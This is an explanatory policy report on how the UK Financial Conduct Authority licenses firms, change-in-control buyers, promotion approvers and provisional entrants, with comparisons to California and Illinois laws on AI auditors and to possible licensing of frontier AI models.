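Without the request for the loan agreements, the last day would have been Friday 27 August. The interruption added ten working days, and the late-August bank holiday pushed the date back by one more day. The FCA must tell the buyer in writing when the period will end and whether an interruption has changed the date.

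The FCA can interrupt the assessment period only once. It can ask more questions afterwards, but the period keeps running while the buyer answers them. It must request any further information by the 50th working day, which would have been 13 August without the interruption.

An interruption ends when the FCA receives the information, subject to a statutory limit of 20 or 30 working days. The limit is 20 working days for a buyer in the UK or Gibraltar that is already supervised as, for example, a bank, insurer or investment firm. It is 30 for a buyer situated or regulated elsewhere, and for a UK buyer without this kind of supervision. Summaries of the rules often give only one limit. *Change in Control* (Simpson, 2023) mentions 20 working days, while the FCA's *Submit a change in control notification* mentions 30.

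Birch is based in the UK but has no financial permission, so the FCA can pause the assessment period for up to 30 working days. If Birch never sent the loan agreements, the period would restart on 16 August and end on 11 October. If a British bank ignored the same request, the period would end on 27 September. In either case, the FCA might object because the information was missing.

Within the 60 days, the FCA must either approve the purchase or issue a warning notice saying that it proposes to object. If it issues the notice on day 60, it still has to consider Birch's reply before making a final decision, so a disputed purchase can take considerably longer.

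The FCA can set in writing how long its approval lasts, and can later extend that period. If it sets no period, the approval lasts for one year, starting with the date of the notice. Birch would commit an offence if it bought the shares after the approval expired without getting approval again. By then it might have new debts or new directors that the FCA had not assessed.

### What happens if the FCA is silent

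If 13 September passes and the FCA has not approved the purchase, sent a warning notice or told Birch that its notice was incomplete, the purchase is deemed approved. Birch can then complete it within the following year.

If the FCA takes too long to assess a change in control, it loses its chance to stop the purchase in advance, whereas a new firm has to wait until the FCA authorises it.

One plausible reason for the difference is that Alder already has permission and the FCA already supervises it, so a late decision does not let an unknown firm start serving the public. The FCA can also object to an existing controller whenever it reasonably believes there are grounds under section 186, whether or not it approved that person in the past. Deemed approval therefore lets Birch buy Alder without committing an offence, but does not guarantee that Birch can keep it.

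Part XII makes an exception for emergencies. When the Bank of England rescues a failing bank, it may transfer the bank's shares to a new owner before the regulator has finished its assessment. Only the Bank of England can use the votes attached to the shares until the regulator decides.

The FCA's time limit for a decision does not start to run until the notice is complete, so deemed approval puts no pressure on the FCA before then. If a notice is incomplete, the FCA must tell the buyer as soon as reasonably practicable. It aims to confirm what is missing within ten working days, but the statute sets no fixed limit. The FCA may also decide later that a notice was incomplete, for instance because the terms of the deal have changed.

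One respondent to the regulators' consultation complained that it had long been unclear how they decide that a notice is complete, and proposed that any confirmation of receipt should start the assessment period. The PRA and FCA replied that a significant proportion of notices do not contain the information they need. This is a fair reason, because a buyer could otherwise gain by sending an empty form and hoping that the FCA ran out of time. But it also leaves the regulators in control of the start date.

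Simpson, a lawyer at RPC, wrote in January 2023 that some clients had waited more than six months for approval. The statutory period is at most 90 working days, or a little over four months, even with the longest interruption. The FCA had been publishing updates about delays in allocating notices to staff, so some of the extra time probably passed before the statutory period began. Buyers can reduce the risk of delay by talking to the FCA before they submit a notice. According to FCA data, notices from buyers who do this become complete sooner on average.

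### Signing the deal before approval

Buyers and sellers of financial firms usually sign a contract first and complete the purchase later. When Birch signs, it promises to buy 60% of Alder if the FCA approves. It gets the shares and their votes only on completion. The FCA therefore does not usually expect a section 178 notice before the parties sign, as long as the contract makes completion conditional on FCA approval.

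This lets the parties fix a price without breaking the law and gives the FCA a definite deal to assess. Birch could send its notice earlier with a draft contract, but Simpson warns that the regulator may call the notice incomplete or want to see the final contract before finishing its assessment.

The contract must not give Birch control before the FCA has approved the acquisition. If it lets Birch use the founders' votes between signing and completion, Birch may acquire control on the day it signs, even though the founders still own the shares. Birch would then have to notify the FCA and get its approval before signing.

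The parties also need to agree on what happens if approval comes late or with conditions. They normally include a long stop date, after which either side can withdraw if the deal has not completed. Conditions are harder to plan for. Birch will want to be able to withdraw if the FCA's conditions ruin the business case, but the founders will worry that it could use a trivial condition as an excuse to back out. Osborne Clarke advises the parties to draft with both risks in mind.

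Similarly, an AI developer could presumably sign contracts with customers while a regulator was still assessing its model, as long as no customer could use the model yet.

### Buying without approval

Birch would commit an offence if it bought the shares without giving notice. It would also commit an offence if it gave notice but completed the purchase before the assessment period ended, unless the FCA had approved the deal or proposed to approve it with conditions. Breaking one of those conditions is also an offence, as is giving the FCA information that is false in an important respect.

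All of these carry a fine. A buyer who goes ahead after the FCA has proposed or decided to object also faces up to two years in prison, because they knew the regulator opposed the deal.

A fine alone would leave Birch in charge of Alder, and nothing in Part XII cancels the purchase automatically. The FCA can object to Birch's control because Birch broke a condition or failed to give notice, but it must first send a warning notice. It can then issue a restriction notice, which can take effect immediately and can stop Birch from voting its shares, selling them, acquiring more through its existing rights or receiving dividends. Birch still owns the shares but can no longer use them to run Alder. Birch can challenge the restriction in the Upper Tribunal.

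If the FCA's objection becomes final and Birch still holds the shares, the FCA can ask the High Court, or the Court of Session in Scotland, to order a sale. The court must consider how large a holding Birch could lawfully have kept, so it might order Birch to sell only part of its stake. The proceeds, minus the costs of the sale, go to whoever had the beneficial interest in the shares, so Birch would get money back, though perhaps less than it paid.

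A forced sale can take control away from Birch because someone else can buy the shares, but it cannot undo any harm Birch caused while in charge. By inference, a regulator could similarly order a developer that launched a hosted model early to suspend access, but it would have no equivalent remedy against a developer that published a model's weights without permission.

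## How the FCA licenses those who approve financial promotions

The FCA decides whether a firm may open for business and whether a buyer may take it over, but it does not usually decide in advance whether a particular investment advertisement may run. An unauthorised business that wants to run one generally needs approval from a private firm, and the FCA decides which firms may give that approval.

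### The restriction in section 21

Cedar Ales, a hypothetical brewery, wants to borrow £1 million from the public by selling bonds that pay 9% a year. A company does not normally need authorisation to issue its own bonds. But Cedar's advertisement for the bonds is a financial promotion, because it invites people to invest and Cedar issues it in the course of business. A brochure or social media post can also be a financial promotion.

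Under section 21 of FSMA, Cedar may issue the advertisement only if an authorised person has approved its content or an exemption applies, such as the one for promotions sent only to investment professionals. Issuing it otherwise is a crime. An authorised firm can issue its own promotions without anyone else's approval.

Cedar asks Alder Advice to approve the advertisement. Alder has to judge whether it complies with the FCA's rules, which generally require it at least to be fair, clear and not misleading. Alder also has to check the facts behind the wording. If the advertisement offers 9%, Alder has to find out whether the brewery could plausibly earn enough to pay it.

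One respondent to an FCA consultation objected that investors might take this kind of check as an endorsement of the product. The FCA replied in its policy statement PS23/13, *Introducing a gateway for firms who approve financial promotions* (2023), that approval is not a recommendation to buy. It added that an approver cannot tell whether a promotion is misleading without knowing whether the product can do what the promotion claims.

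### Why approvers now need permission

Until February 2024, almost any authorised firm could approve promotions for others. A firm authorised to arrange car insurance could, in principle, approve an advertisement for brewery bonds. Approving promotions was not itself a regulated activity, so the FCA had not assessed firms for it and did not regularly collect data on who did it. When the FCA consulted on the new gateway, it knew of 39 active firms that had approved promotions for others and still could, and guessed that as many as 100 might apply.

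The FCA concluded that authorised firms were approving too many promotions that broke its rules, and that people were buying high-risk investments unsuitable for them as a result. It blamed some of the harm on approvers who had checked advertised returns poorly or not at all.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Authorised firms amended or withdrew 8,582 promotions in 2022, up from 573 in 2021. These figures include promotions that firms issued for themselves, and the increase may partly reflect a more active regulator. The FCA also had nine open enforcement investigations into approvals, but acknowledged that it lacked the data to say how common the harm was.

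Section 20 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 added section 21(2A) to FSMA, under which an authorised person may approve a promotion only with the FCA's permission or under an exemption. The FCA gives that permission under a new section 55NA.

If Alder approves Cedar's advertisement without permission, it is in the same position as a firm that has broken a requirement. Its approval presumably does not count for section 21, so Cedar could be in breach too.

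The FCA may refuse one of these permissions if refusal appears desirable to advance any of its operational objectives, which do not include economic growth. The current test for attaching conditions to a change in control is similar, but here meeting the test is enough for an outright refusal. The FCA may also grant a permission on narrower terms than the firm requested, and can later vary or cancel it on its own initiative.

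### What an applicant has to show

Alder would pay £5,000 to apply. PS23/13 lists what the FCA wants to know, including:

- who will approve promotions, and what experience they have of the products concerned
- how Alder will check that an offer is genuine and commercially viable, and that fees will not make the advertised return unrealistic
- how it will keep records, monitor promotions after approving them where the rules require it, and withdraw an approval
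- how many promotions it expects to approve, what it will charge and how much of its revenue will come from this work.

Section 55NA allows the FCA to give a general permission to approve promotions, but in practice an applicant names the types of product it wants to cover. The FCA assesses the applicant against the rules for those types. If Alder applies to cover bonds and cryptoassets but knows only about bonds, the FCA can either invite Alder to amend its application or issue the usual warning notice proposing a narrower permission.

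Alder would not need to go back to the FCA for each new bond, or tell it each time one of the staff who approve promotions was replaced. But it would have to turn down any bond it was not competent to judge. If Alder lost its expertise in bonds altogether, the FCA would expect it to stop approving promotions for them, give notice and consider changing its permission.

The FCA may also cancel a permission if the firm has neither approved nor refused a promotion for 12 months. One respondent pointed out that this could hurt firms that work on stock market flotations, because long periods can pass with few or none. The FCA promised to ask firms the reasons for their inactivity before cancelling.

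A firm doesn't need permission to approve:

- its own promotions, for an unauthorised person to communicate
- promotions by unauthorised companies in its own group
- promotions by its appointed representatives, for regulated activities for which it has accepted responsibility.

The gateway therefore leaves out authorised firms that advertise their own products, as London Capital & Finance did before it collapsed in 2019.

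### How existing approvers moved across

Some firms were already earning money from approvals, and an immediate ban would have stopped them until the FCA decided their applications. The FCA therefore opened an application window from 6 November 2023 to 6 February 2024. Authorised firms that applied in time could continue approving promotions until the FCA decided. Other firms had to stop on 7 February, and if they applied later, they had to wait for permission before approving promotions again.

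If the FCA refused a firm that had applied in time, the firm had to stop approving promotions, but its existing approvals remained valid. Advertisers could therefore keep running lawful advertisements that the firm had already approved. The firm still had to monitor those promotions where the rules required it.

The FCA had six or twelve months to decide, the same as for authorisation, but a slow decision harmed these firms much less than it harms a new business.

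### What approvers must report

The FCA first proposed that approvers notify it of every promotion within a week of approving it. Of the respondents, 43% opposed this and 39% supported it. One firm said it approved about 60 promotional items a week. Five respondents doubted that the FCA could review the notifications as fast as they came in.

The FCA then narrowed the rule. Approvers must send it a copy of a promotion within seven days of approving it only if the product is a cryptoasset or one that firms may not mass-market to ordinary investors. For any product, they must also tell the FCA within seven days if they withdraw or amend an approval because they are concerned about consumer harm or the advertiser's honesty. If the FCA has doubts about a firm's work, it can ask that firm for more information.

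Every approver also reports to the FCA twice a year, even if it has approved nothing. The report gives the number of promotions it approved for each type of product, the number of complaints, its revenue from approvals and its total revenue. The FCA could use these reports to notice that a firm had started approving promotions for a type of product it had never handled before. But it would usually find out months later, and even the seven-day notices arrive after the firm has approved the promotion.

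### How many firms got permission

In October 2025 the FCA said, in reply to a freedom of information request, that 107 firms had applied in the first window. Of these, 75 had received permission, one had been rejected and one was still waiting. The other 30 applications had been withdrawn. Another 27 authorised firms had applied since then, and 17 of them had received permission. The FCA had not cancelled any firm's permission.

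Some of the 30 withdrawals probably came from firms that would otherwise have been refused, since the FCA explained in an earlier response that most firms facing refusal of authorisation prefer to withdraw. Others may have come from firms that found they were exempt or decided that the work wasn't worth it. The one rejection is also ambiguous, because in that earlier response the FCA used "rejected" for applications that firms had filled in incorrectly and "refused" for those that failed on their merits.

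The FCA appears to have missed its deadline for the undecided application by months. The application window closed on 6 February 2024, so the twelve-month limit should have run out by February 2025 at the latest. Under the transitional rule, the firm could keep approving promotions while it waited for a decision.

### Licensing the checker

Under this gateway, the FCA licenses approvers instead of checking each promotion itself. It made a manageable number of decisions about approvers, who then make far more decisions about advertisements. If the FCA had to clear every promotion, it would need far more staff, and Cedar might wait months to publish a brochure.

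The FCA gives up some control in return. It has to rely on Alder's judgement of Cedar's bonds, and it usually learns that an approver is careless only after people have seen the promotions. It can then limit the damage by restricting the approver's permission or using its other powers to get money back for customers. Investors generally cannot take a complaint about an approval to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free alternative to going to court. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA on behalf of consumers, strongly opposed this exclusion, but most other respondents supported it. The FCA feared that extending the ombudsman's role would drive approvers out of the market.

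Approver permission is still stronger than a quality mark, because under section 21 an advertiser that cannot find a willing approver cannot lawfully run the advertisement unless an exemption applies.

### When the advertiser pays the approver

Cedar pays Alder to check its advertisement. If Alder refuses to approve it, Cedar can try another approver, and Alder may lose Cedar's future business. This gives Alder a reason to be lenient, which licensing Alder on competence alone does not remove.

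The FCA does not ban or cap fees for approving promotions, but applicants must disclose what they will charge and what share of their revenue they expect from approvals. The half-yearly reports show how these figures change. The FCA wants to see how heavily a firm relies on approvals. Some respondents objected that they don't charge separately for this work, and the FCA told them to attribute a suitable share of their revenue to it.

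These figures would help the FCA identify only some of the risky firms. Suppose Alder and another firm each have revenue of £400,000, of which Alder earns £20,000 from approvals and the other firm earns £380,000. The FCA can see from the reports that the second firm depends on approvals, but not whether the £380,000 comes from fifty advertisers or two. A firm with only two will find it much harder to refuse either of them.

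Approvers also risk losing all their income from approvals if they are lenient, because the FCA can take away their permission. For a firm with many clients, that should matter more than one advertiser's fee. But the threat works only if approvers believe the FCA will notice bad approvals and act on them, and by October 2025 it had not cancelled any permissions. The approvers may be doing good work, or the FCA may prefer milder measures or not yet have found the bad approvers.

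Another weak point is that firms can shop around for an approver. The FCA suggests that approvers consider telling it when they refuse a promotion because the product seemed illegitimate. It does not require them to report every refusal, so a second approver may never learn that the first one refused.

### AI auditors in California and Illinois

Some proposals for AI, including Amodei's, also rely on licensed private testers. Two American states have passed laws on AI auditors, though judging from their texts, neither law creates a licensing system quite like the FCA's.

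California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1405 in September 2026. From 1 January 2029, only those on a state register may offer, sell or carry out a covered AI audit, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law.

To register with California, an auditor pays a fee and files information including any relevant certifications, the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about the reliability of its methods. It does not have to pass a competence test first, and the state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. A registered auditor must use suitably skilled people and follow recognised standards where they exist. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after giving it a chance to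 correct the breach.

The rules on independence are more detailed than anything in PS23/13. An auditor may not assess its own work, or take on an audit if it has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had a significant role in the subject of the audit. Reasonable pay for the audit is not in itself a conflict. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client in the 12 months after an audit, but the final law forbids this only during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

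AB 1405 regulates people who carry out audits that other laws or customers call for, and these auditors report to the client. It does not itself require any developer to have an audit. CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed it along with SB 813. A California State Assembly committee analysis, written before SB 813 became law, described a commission that would set audit standards and criteria for designating qualified auditors as independent verification organisations. That designation could come closer to the FCA's test of competence than the register does.

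Illinois instead started by requiring developers to get audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. California and New York also have laws on frontier developers, but only Illinois requires this audit, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

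The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted versions of its published safety documents, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the Act does not create a state licence for auditors.

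The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and reporting, which require it to write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had complied in full without finding that any particular model was safe. The developer doesn't need the auditor's agreement to launch a model. It must publish a report on the model's risks by the day of deployment, and from January 2027 it must have a current disclosure statement on file with the state, but both requirements are only to provide information.

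| | FCA approver permission | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker examines | Each promotion | Controls needed to comply with state law | The developer's compliance with the Act's safety rules |
| How the state vets the checker | Assesses it before giving permission | Registers it without endorsing it | Sets qualifications but issues no licence |
| Whether a release needs the checker's consent | Yes, unless an exemption applies | No | No |
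| Main rule on payment | The approver reports its fee income | Reasonable pay is allowed | Pay may not depend on the results |

Neither American law would give a tester the power that section 21 gives Alder over Cedar's advertisement. To copy the FCA's arrangement, a government would have to assess testers before licensing them and forbid developers from launching a model without a licensed tester's approval.

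The case for delegation is weaker for frontier models in one respect, because there are far fewer launches to review than financial promotions. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and each launches a limited number, so a public body with enough staff and access could plausibly examine every important launch itself. Delegation would make more sense if most people who know how to test these models worked for private firms and the state could not recruit enough of them.

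The conflict of interest would probably be worse for testers of frontier models. An approver that loses Cedar can find another brewery, but a tester may have only four or five possible clients, and refusing one launch could cost it a large part of its income. The Illinois ban on payment by results would not solve this, because a developer could pay the full fee and hire another tester the following year. Under section 166 of FSMA, the FCA can appoint an expert to report on a firm and charge the cost to the firm. An AI regulator could similarly choose the tester and bill the developer.

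## Provisional permission and changes after approval

The FCA can withdraw Alder's permission to approve promotions if Alder does the work badly, and it has similar powers over most of what it permits. A regulator that can later narrow or withdraw a permission takes less risk when it approves a firm that is nearly ready. It can reduce the risk further by approving only part of what the firm wants to do, or by limiting how long the approval lasts.

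### When conditions take effect

The conditions on a permission can apply at different times:

- Before the act. The firm must do something before it may start. If the FCA is "minded to approve" Alder once the promised capital is in the bank, Alder has to raise the money before it can advise anyone.
- While the activity continues. The firm may start, but it must keep to a rule for as long as it carries on. The order that stops Alder from holding client money is an example.
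- On a set date. The permission ends or comes up for review. After Brexit, firms from the European Economic Area could get temporary permission to keep serving UK customers while they applied for full authorisation. That scheme closed at the end of 2023.

A condition that a firm must meet before it gets permission is the easiest to enforce, because the FCA can withhold permission until the firm meets it. But such a condition can test only what a firm can show before it has customers. A continuing condition lets the FCA learn from how the firm behaves, though somebody has to notice if the firm breaks it.

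An end date shifts the burden of acting from the FCA to the firm. If the FCA begins to doubt a firm with permanent permission, it must find legal grounds, write a notice and perhaps defend its decision in the Upper Tribunal. When a temporary permission is about to run out, the firm has to make a case for keeping it, and will normally lose it by doing nothing.

UK regulators combine these kinds of condition when they give new firms partial permission. They have one scheme for new banks and another for firms that want to test an innovation, and the Treasury has proposed a third.

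### New banks in mobilisation

Raising money before authorisation is especially hard for a new bank, because it needs reliable payment software, people who can spot fraud, and a lot of capital. Since 2013, the regulators have addressed this by offering new banks an optional stage called mobilisation, in which the bank is authorised but can do very little business.

Suppose a start-up called Elm Bank chooses this route. The PRA authorises it, with the FCA's consent, but caps its total deposits across all customers at £50,000. Elm could take £500 each from a hundred employees and friends, which is too little to make money from but enough to test whether payments arrive and whether the app shows the right balance.

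Elm normally has 12 months to finish hiring, complete its systems and raise the rest of its capital. It then asks the regulators to lift the cap. Elm's investors no longer face the risk that the regulators will refuse to authorise it, but they could still lose their money if Elm never leaves mobilisation.

Some firms spend more than a year in mobilisation. Revolut, a payments company that already served millions of people in the UK under a different licence, got its restricted banking authorisation in July 2024 and was still in mobilisation more than a year later. The cap stays until the regulators lift it, so a delay costs the bank money but does not expose the public to a bank that isn't ready.

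If Elm fails during mobilisation, it will owe its depositors no more than £50,000 in total. The regulators can therefore authorise it while important parts of the bank are unfinished.

### Restricted authorisation in the sandbox

The FCA opened its regulatory sandbox in 2016 for firms that want to test an innovative product on real customers. An applicant has to show that its idea is new, could benefit consumers and needs a live test, and that the firm is ready to run one.

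An unauthorised firm needs authorisation even to run a test if the test involves a regulated activity. The FCA can give it a restricted authorisation that covers only the test. The FCA and the firm agree in advance on matters such as how many customers can take part, how long the test will last and how the firm will compensate anyone it harms. The firm must meet the threshold conditions, but only for a business the size of the test, which is much easier than meeting them for a national launch.

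When the test ends, the firm can either ask the FCA to lift the restrictions or give up its permission. A good result doesn't guarantee approval, because a product that works well for 300 volunteers who know they are in a trial may work badly for 300,000 people who haven't read the terms.

Authorised firms can use the sandbox too. They mostly need guidance, or a waiver of an FCA rule that gets in the way of the test. The FCA can also promise not to take disciplinary action over a test if the firm follows the agreed plan, but that promise does not stop customers from suing.

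### The Treasury's provisional licences

HM Treasury's *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* (2025) sets out a scheme for firms that have moved beyond testing an idea but may still lack the money, staff or systems for full authorisation. Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, suggested the scheme after ministers wrote to the main regulators on Christmas Eve 2024 to ask how they could do more for growth.

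The scheme is only for firms that do not yet have FCA authorisation, so authorised firms cannot use it to add an activity. Firms that the PRA would also regulate cannot use it either, because new banks and insurers have their own mobilisation schemes. The Treasury also excludes activities being regulated for the first time. An AI scheme could not copy that exclusion, because every developer would be new to regulation when the regime began.

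Products whose harm may appear only after the licence has ended are unlikely to qualify. The Treasury's example is pension advice. Within these limits the FCA would decide who is eligible, and it could start with a few areas or products.

Damson, a hypothetical start-up, wants to make three-month loans for household repairs. It has enough money for about two years, no permanent head of compliance and a credit model it has tested only on old data. The FCA would probably refuse it full authorisation, because Damson could not show that it would keep meeting the threshold conditions indefinitely.

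To get a provisional licence, Damson would only have to show that it could meet the conditions until the licence ended, so two years' funding might be enough. When judging Damson's capital, its compliance and audit arrangements, and its business model, the FCA would also take into account how young the firm was. Damson could leave much of the detail required for full authorisation until later, and use the licence period to recruit managers, finish its policies and test its systems.

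The Treasury would still require Damson to be honest and cooperative with the FCA from the start, and to show that it could wind down in an orderly way if it never got full authorisation. The FCA would therefore have to plan for failure before it let the firm open, which is sensible because many start-ups fail.

#### Limits while the licence lasts

HM Treasury wants the provisional licence to last for a fixed term of up to 18 months. During that time the FCA would restrict how much business the firm could do and what kind, for example by capping the number or value of its sales. It could also forbid long-term business that would continue after the licence ended. It would watch the firm more closely than a similar firm with full authorisation, and would have all its usual powers if something went wrong.

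The firm has less than the full term to build a lending record, because it has to apply for full authorisation before the term ends. Suppose Damson's licence runs from 1 March 2028 to 31 August 2029. If the four-month limit in the Bill applied to a complete application, Damson would need to apply by the end of April 2029 to be sure of a decision in time, with 14 months of lending to show the FCA. With the ten-month limit for an incomplete application, it would have to apply by the end of October 2028, after eight months of lending.

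The FCA plans a separate application process for these firms, so the timing could be more favourable to them than that. The FCA would use what the firm had already submitted, stay in contact throughout and give detailed feedback.

#### What happens at the end

If Damson did not have full authorisation by 31 August 2029, its permission would expire. It would have to stop its regulated activities and work with the FCA to wind down any products customers still held.

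The Treasury allows one exception. Damson could get an extension if it had applied in good time and done what the FCA asked, but the FCA had not yet decided. This is more generous than the rule for an ordinary new firm, which has to stay closed for as long as the FCA takes. The extension also matters more, because by then Damson would have customers and staff to pay.

A lender is hard to wind down because its loans can outlast its permission. Damson might make a loan in August that the borrower would not finish repaying until November, and exercising a lender's rights under a consumer loan is itself generally a regulated activity. The Treasury does not explain how a firm that has lost permission for regulated activities could wind down its products. The FCA could require Damson to stop lending by the end of May, but Damson would then have no new business for three months while it waited for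 a decision.

European firms that left the temporary scheme without full authorisation could continue to service their existing UK contracts under separate rules, for up to 15 years for insurance contracts and five years for most others. Provisional licences would probably need a similar arrangement, though for months instead of years.

It is also unclear whether provisional licences would help firms raise money. The Treasury hopes that a firm could use its early results to attract investors. That seems plausible for a firm that does well quickly, but some investors will be wary of a business that may have to close on a known date.

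#### The legislation

Clauses 29 and 30 of the Financial Services and Markets Bill would create the scheme, a minister told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*).

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Delivering The Leeds Reforms (And More)* (2026) that the Bill would let the FCA grant a temporary Part 4A permission if it judges that the firm will meet the threshold conditions during the provisional period. The conditions would therefore still apply, but the firm would have to meet them for a shorter time.

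Simmons & Simmons say the Bill as introduced lets a provisional licence last up to two years, rather than the Treasury's 18 months. The Treasury may have wanted room for extensions, but that is a guess. According to UK Parliament, the Bill has two more Commons stages after the committee stage before the Lords consider any amendments, so nobody can get a provisional licence yet.

| | Mobilisation | Sandbox authorisation | Provisional licence |
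|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | New banks, with a similar scheme for insurers | Firms testing an innovation | Early-stage firms that only the FCA would regulate |
| Cap on business | £50,000 in total deposits for a bank | The size of the agreed test | A limit that the FCA would set |
| Time | Normally 12 months | The length of the test | Up to 18 months in the Treasury's design, two years in the Bill as introduced |
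| If the firm makes no progress | The cap stays in place | The restrictions stay in place | The permission expires |
| Available in December 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

### Changing a permission without the firm's consent

A firm with full authorisation has no end date to worry about, so the FCA has to act if it wants to change the firm's permission. Under section 55J of FSMA, it can vary or cancel a permission on its own initiative if:

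- the firm is failing to meet the threshold conditions, or is likely to fail
- the firm has not carried on the regulated activity for at least 12 months
- the change appears desirable to advance one of the FCA's operational objectives, such as protecting consumers.

Section 55L lets the FCA impose a new requirement on the same grounds. It does not have to prove that the firm has broken a rule or that a customer has lost money. If Alder's only expert on bonds resigns, the FCA can stop Alder from recommending bonds before anyone gets bad advice.

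Under section 55Y, the FCA sends the firm a written supervisory notice that explains the change and the reasons for it. The change can take effect immediately or on a stated date only if the FCA reasonably considers this necessary. Otherwise, the FCA must wait until the firm has used up its chances to challenge the decision or let them pass.

Suppose the FCA learns that Alder has been taking clients' money in breach of its requirement, and that some of the money is missing. The FCA could order Alder the same day to stop all regulated business and, under section 55P, forbid it to dispose of its assets. If the FCA tells Alder's bank about the asset restriction, the bank can refuse Alder's instructions to move money without breaching their contract.

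Cancelling a permission usually takes longer, because the FCA has to send a warning notice and a decision notice, as it does when it refuses an application. In an emergency it therefore tends to order the firm to stop trading first. The firm stays authorised for the time being, so the FCA keeps its full powers over a business that may still hold people's money.

### Voluntary requirements

The FCA often prefers to tell a firm its concerns and invite the firm to apply for a requirement on its own permission, rather than impose one. Once the FCA grants it, this "voluntary requirement" binds the firm as much as an imposed one, and the FCA has fined banks for breaking requirements they had agreed to.

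Both sides can gain from this. The FCA can protect customers without preparing and defending a full case. Alder can suggest wording that deals with the problem with less damage to its business, and it avoids a published notice of the FCA's criticisms. The public register of financial firms will usually still show the requirement.

Calling the requirement "voluntary" overstates Alder's freedom to refuse. Its directors will know that the FCA can impose something harsher if they decline, and they may have only a day or two to decide. By agreeing, Alder also loses an early chance to challenge the FCA, because the FCA has only granted what Alder asked for. If Alder later wants to drop the requirement, it has to apply to have it cancelled. It can go to the Tribunal if the FCA refuses, but it must comply in the meantime.

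This matters for oversight as well as for Alder, because when firms agree to most restrictions, few cases reach a judge and other firms learn less about what the FCA can properly demand.

### How a firm can challenge a change

If the FCA imposes a change, the firm can object to the FCA in writing, go to the Upper Tribunal within the usual 28 days, or both. If the FCA receives objections, it must consider them and then send a second notice that confirms, alters or drops the change.

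An immediate requirement stays in force while the firm challenges it. The Tribunal can suspend the requirement until the hearing, but only if satisfied that suspension would not harm the people the requirement protects, or the smooth operation or integrity of the market. A firm that the FCA accuses of misusing clients' money will struggle to meet that test.

The full hearing works much like a challenge to a refusal, but the result may come many months after the first notice. A small firm with no income could have closed by then, so winning might clear its name without saving the business.

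FSMA would protect the FCA from claims for damages over the mistake unless it had acted in bad faith or breached human rights law. This makes it easier for the FCA to act early on incomplete evidence, but the firm bears most of the cost when the FCA is wrong.

### When the firm has already grown

These powers work best on a firm that is still small. Suppose Alder gets permission to advise the public and does well. Five years later it has 30 employees, a bank loan it took out to expand, and 4,000 personal clients who each pay £500 a year. It has advised 1,500 of those clients to buy bonds in property developments. The FCA then decides that these bonds are too risky for ordinary savers and that Alder does not understand them. It orders Alder to stop recommending the bonds and to stop taking on new personal clients.

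The order applies immediately to future sales, but 1,500 people still own the bonds, and the FCA cannot cancel their purchases by changing Alder's permission. Section 20 does not generally make a transaction void even when a firm acts outside its permission, and Alder was within its permission when it gave the advice. The clients can try to sell, but they may find few buyers for bonds the FCA has just criticised.

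If Alder broke the rules when it gave the advice, the FCA can require it to review its past sales and compensate the clients. If Alder followed the rules and the bonds did badly, the clients will usually bear the loss.

Paying compensation could also bankrupt Alder. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme would then pay eligible clients up to a limit and recover the money through levies on other financial firms. An adviser who had always refused to recommend property bonds would help pay for Alder's mistakes. Alder's owners would lose their investment, its staff would lose their jobs, and its bank might lose part of the loan.

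The FCA has to weigh these effects before it acts. A sudden order might protect the next thousand clients but leave the existing 4,000 without an adviser. The FCA could limit the disruption by letting Alder continue to serve existing clients, or by giving it six months to find them another firm. But a slower change leaves some people at risk for longer, and the larger Alder grows, the stronger the case for delay will look.

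Partial permission avoids much of this problem because the firm cannot grow until it has satisfied the regulator. Closing Elm Bank during mobilisation would mean returning £50,000, and Damson would open with a cap on its lending and a plan for winding down. Unlike Alder, both firms would know from the start that their permission was incomplete, so they would have less reason to sign a ten-year lease.

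The harm from withdrawing an AI model would presumably also depend on how many people had come to rely on it. A regulator could probably withdraw a hosted model from 200 security teams at a week's notice with little harm. If 10,000 companies had built the model into their payroll and customer service systems, the same order would hurt many people who had done nothing wrong, and the regulator would be much more reluctant to issue it.

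## How well the FCA's gateways have worked

The FCA publishes a lot about how quickly it decides applications, less about whom it keeps out, and very little about whether firms obey their conditions. Most of the evidence on conditions comes from firms it has caught breaking them. Its performance figures also do not measure the risk that people will see a firm is authorised and trust it with their money in business the FCA has never assessed.

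### The backlog of 2021–22

In July 2021 the FCA had about 8,000 undecided applications to approve individuals for jobs in regulated firms, and applications from firms had piled up too. The FCA (2022) gave several reasons for the delays. It had begun to examine applicants' finances and business models more closely after the collapse of London Capital & Finance. The rules on senior managers had been extended, which led to about 500 extra applications a month. Many applicants, especially cryptoasset and payments businesses, had sent in poor or incomplete forms.

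Even so, the FCA decided 97.8% of applications for authorisation within the statutory limit in 2021–22. It was late on only 3 of the 1,254 applications to change an existing permission. It missed its target for changes in control, but did not report the percentage. Case officers had been receiving these notices close to the end of the 60 working days, after which a purchase is treated as approved. An unsuitable buyer could therefore have been approved by default because the FCA was short of staff.

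The FCA tackled the backlog largely by adding people. It recruited 95 more permanent staff in 2021–22, brought in temporary help and let senior managers make more of the decisions. By October 2022 its caseload was about 47% smaller than in December 2021.

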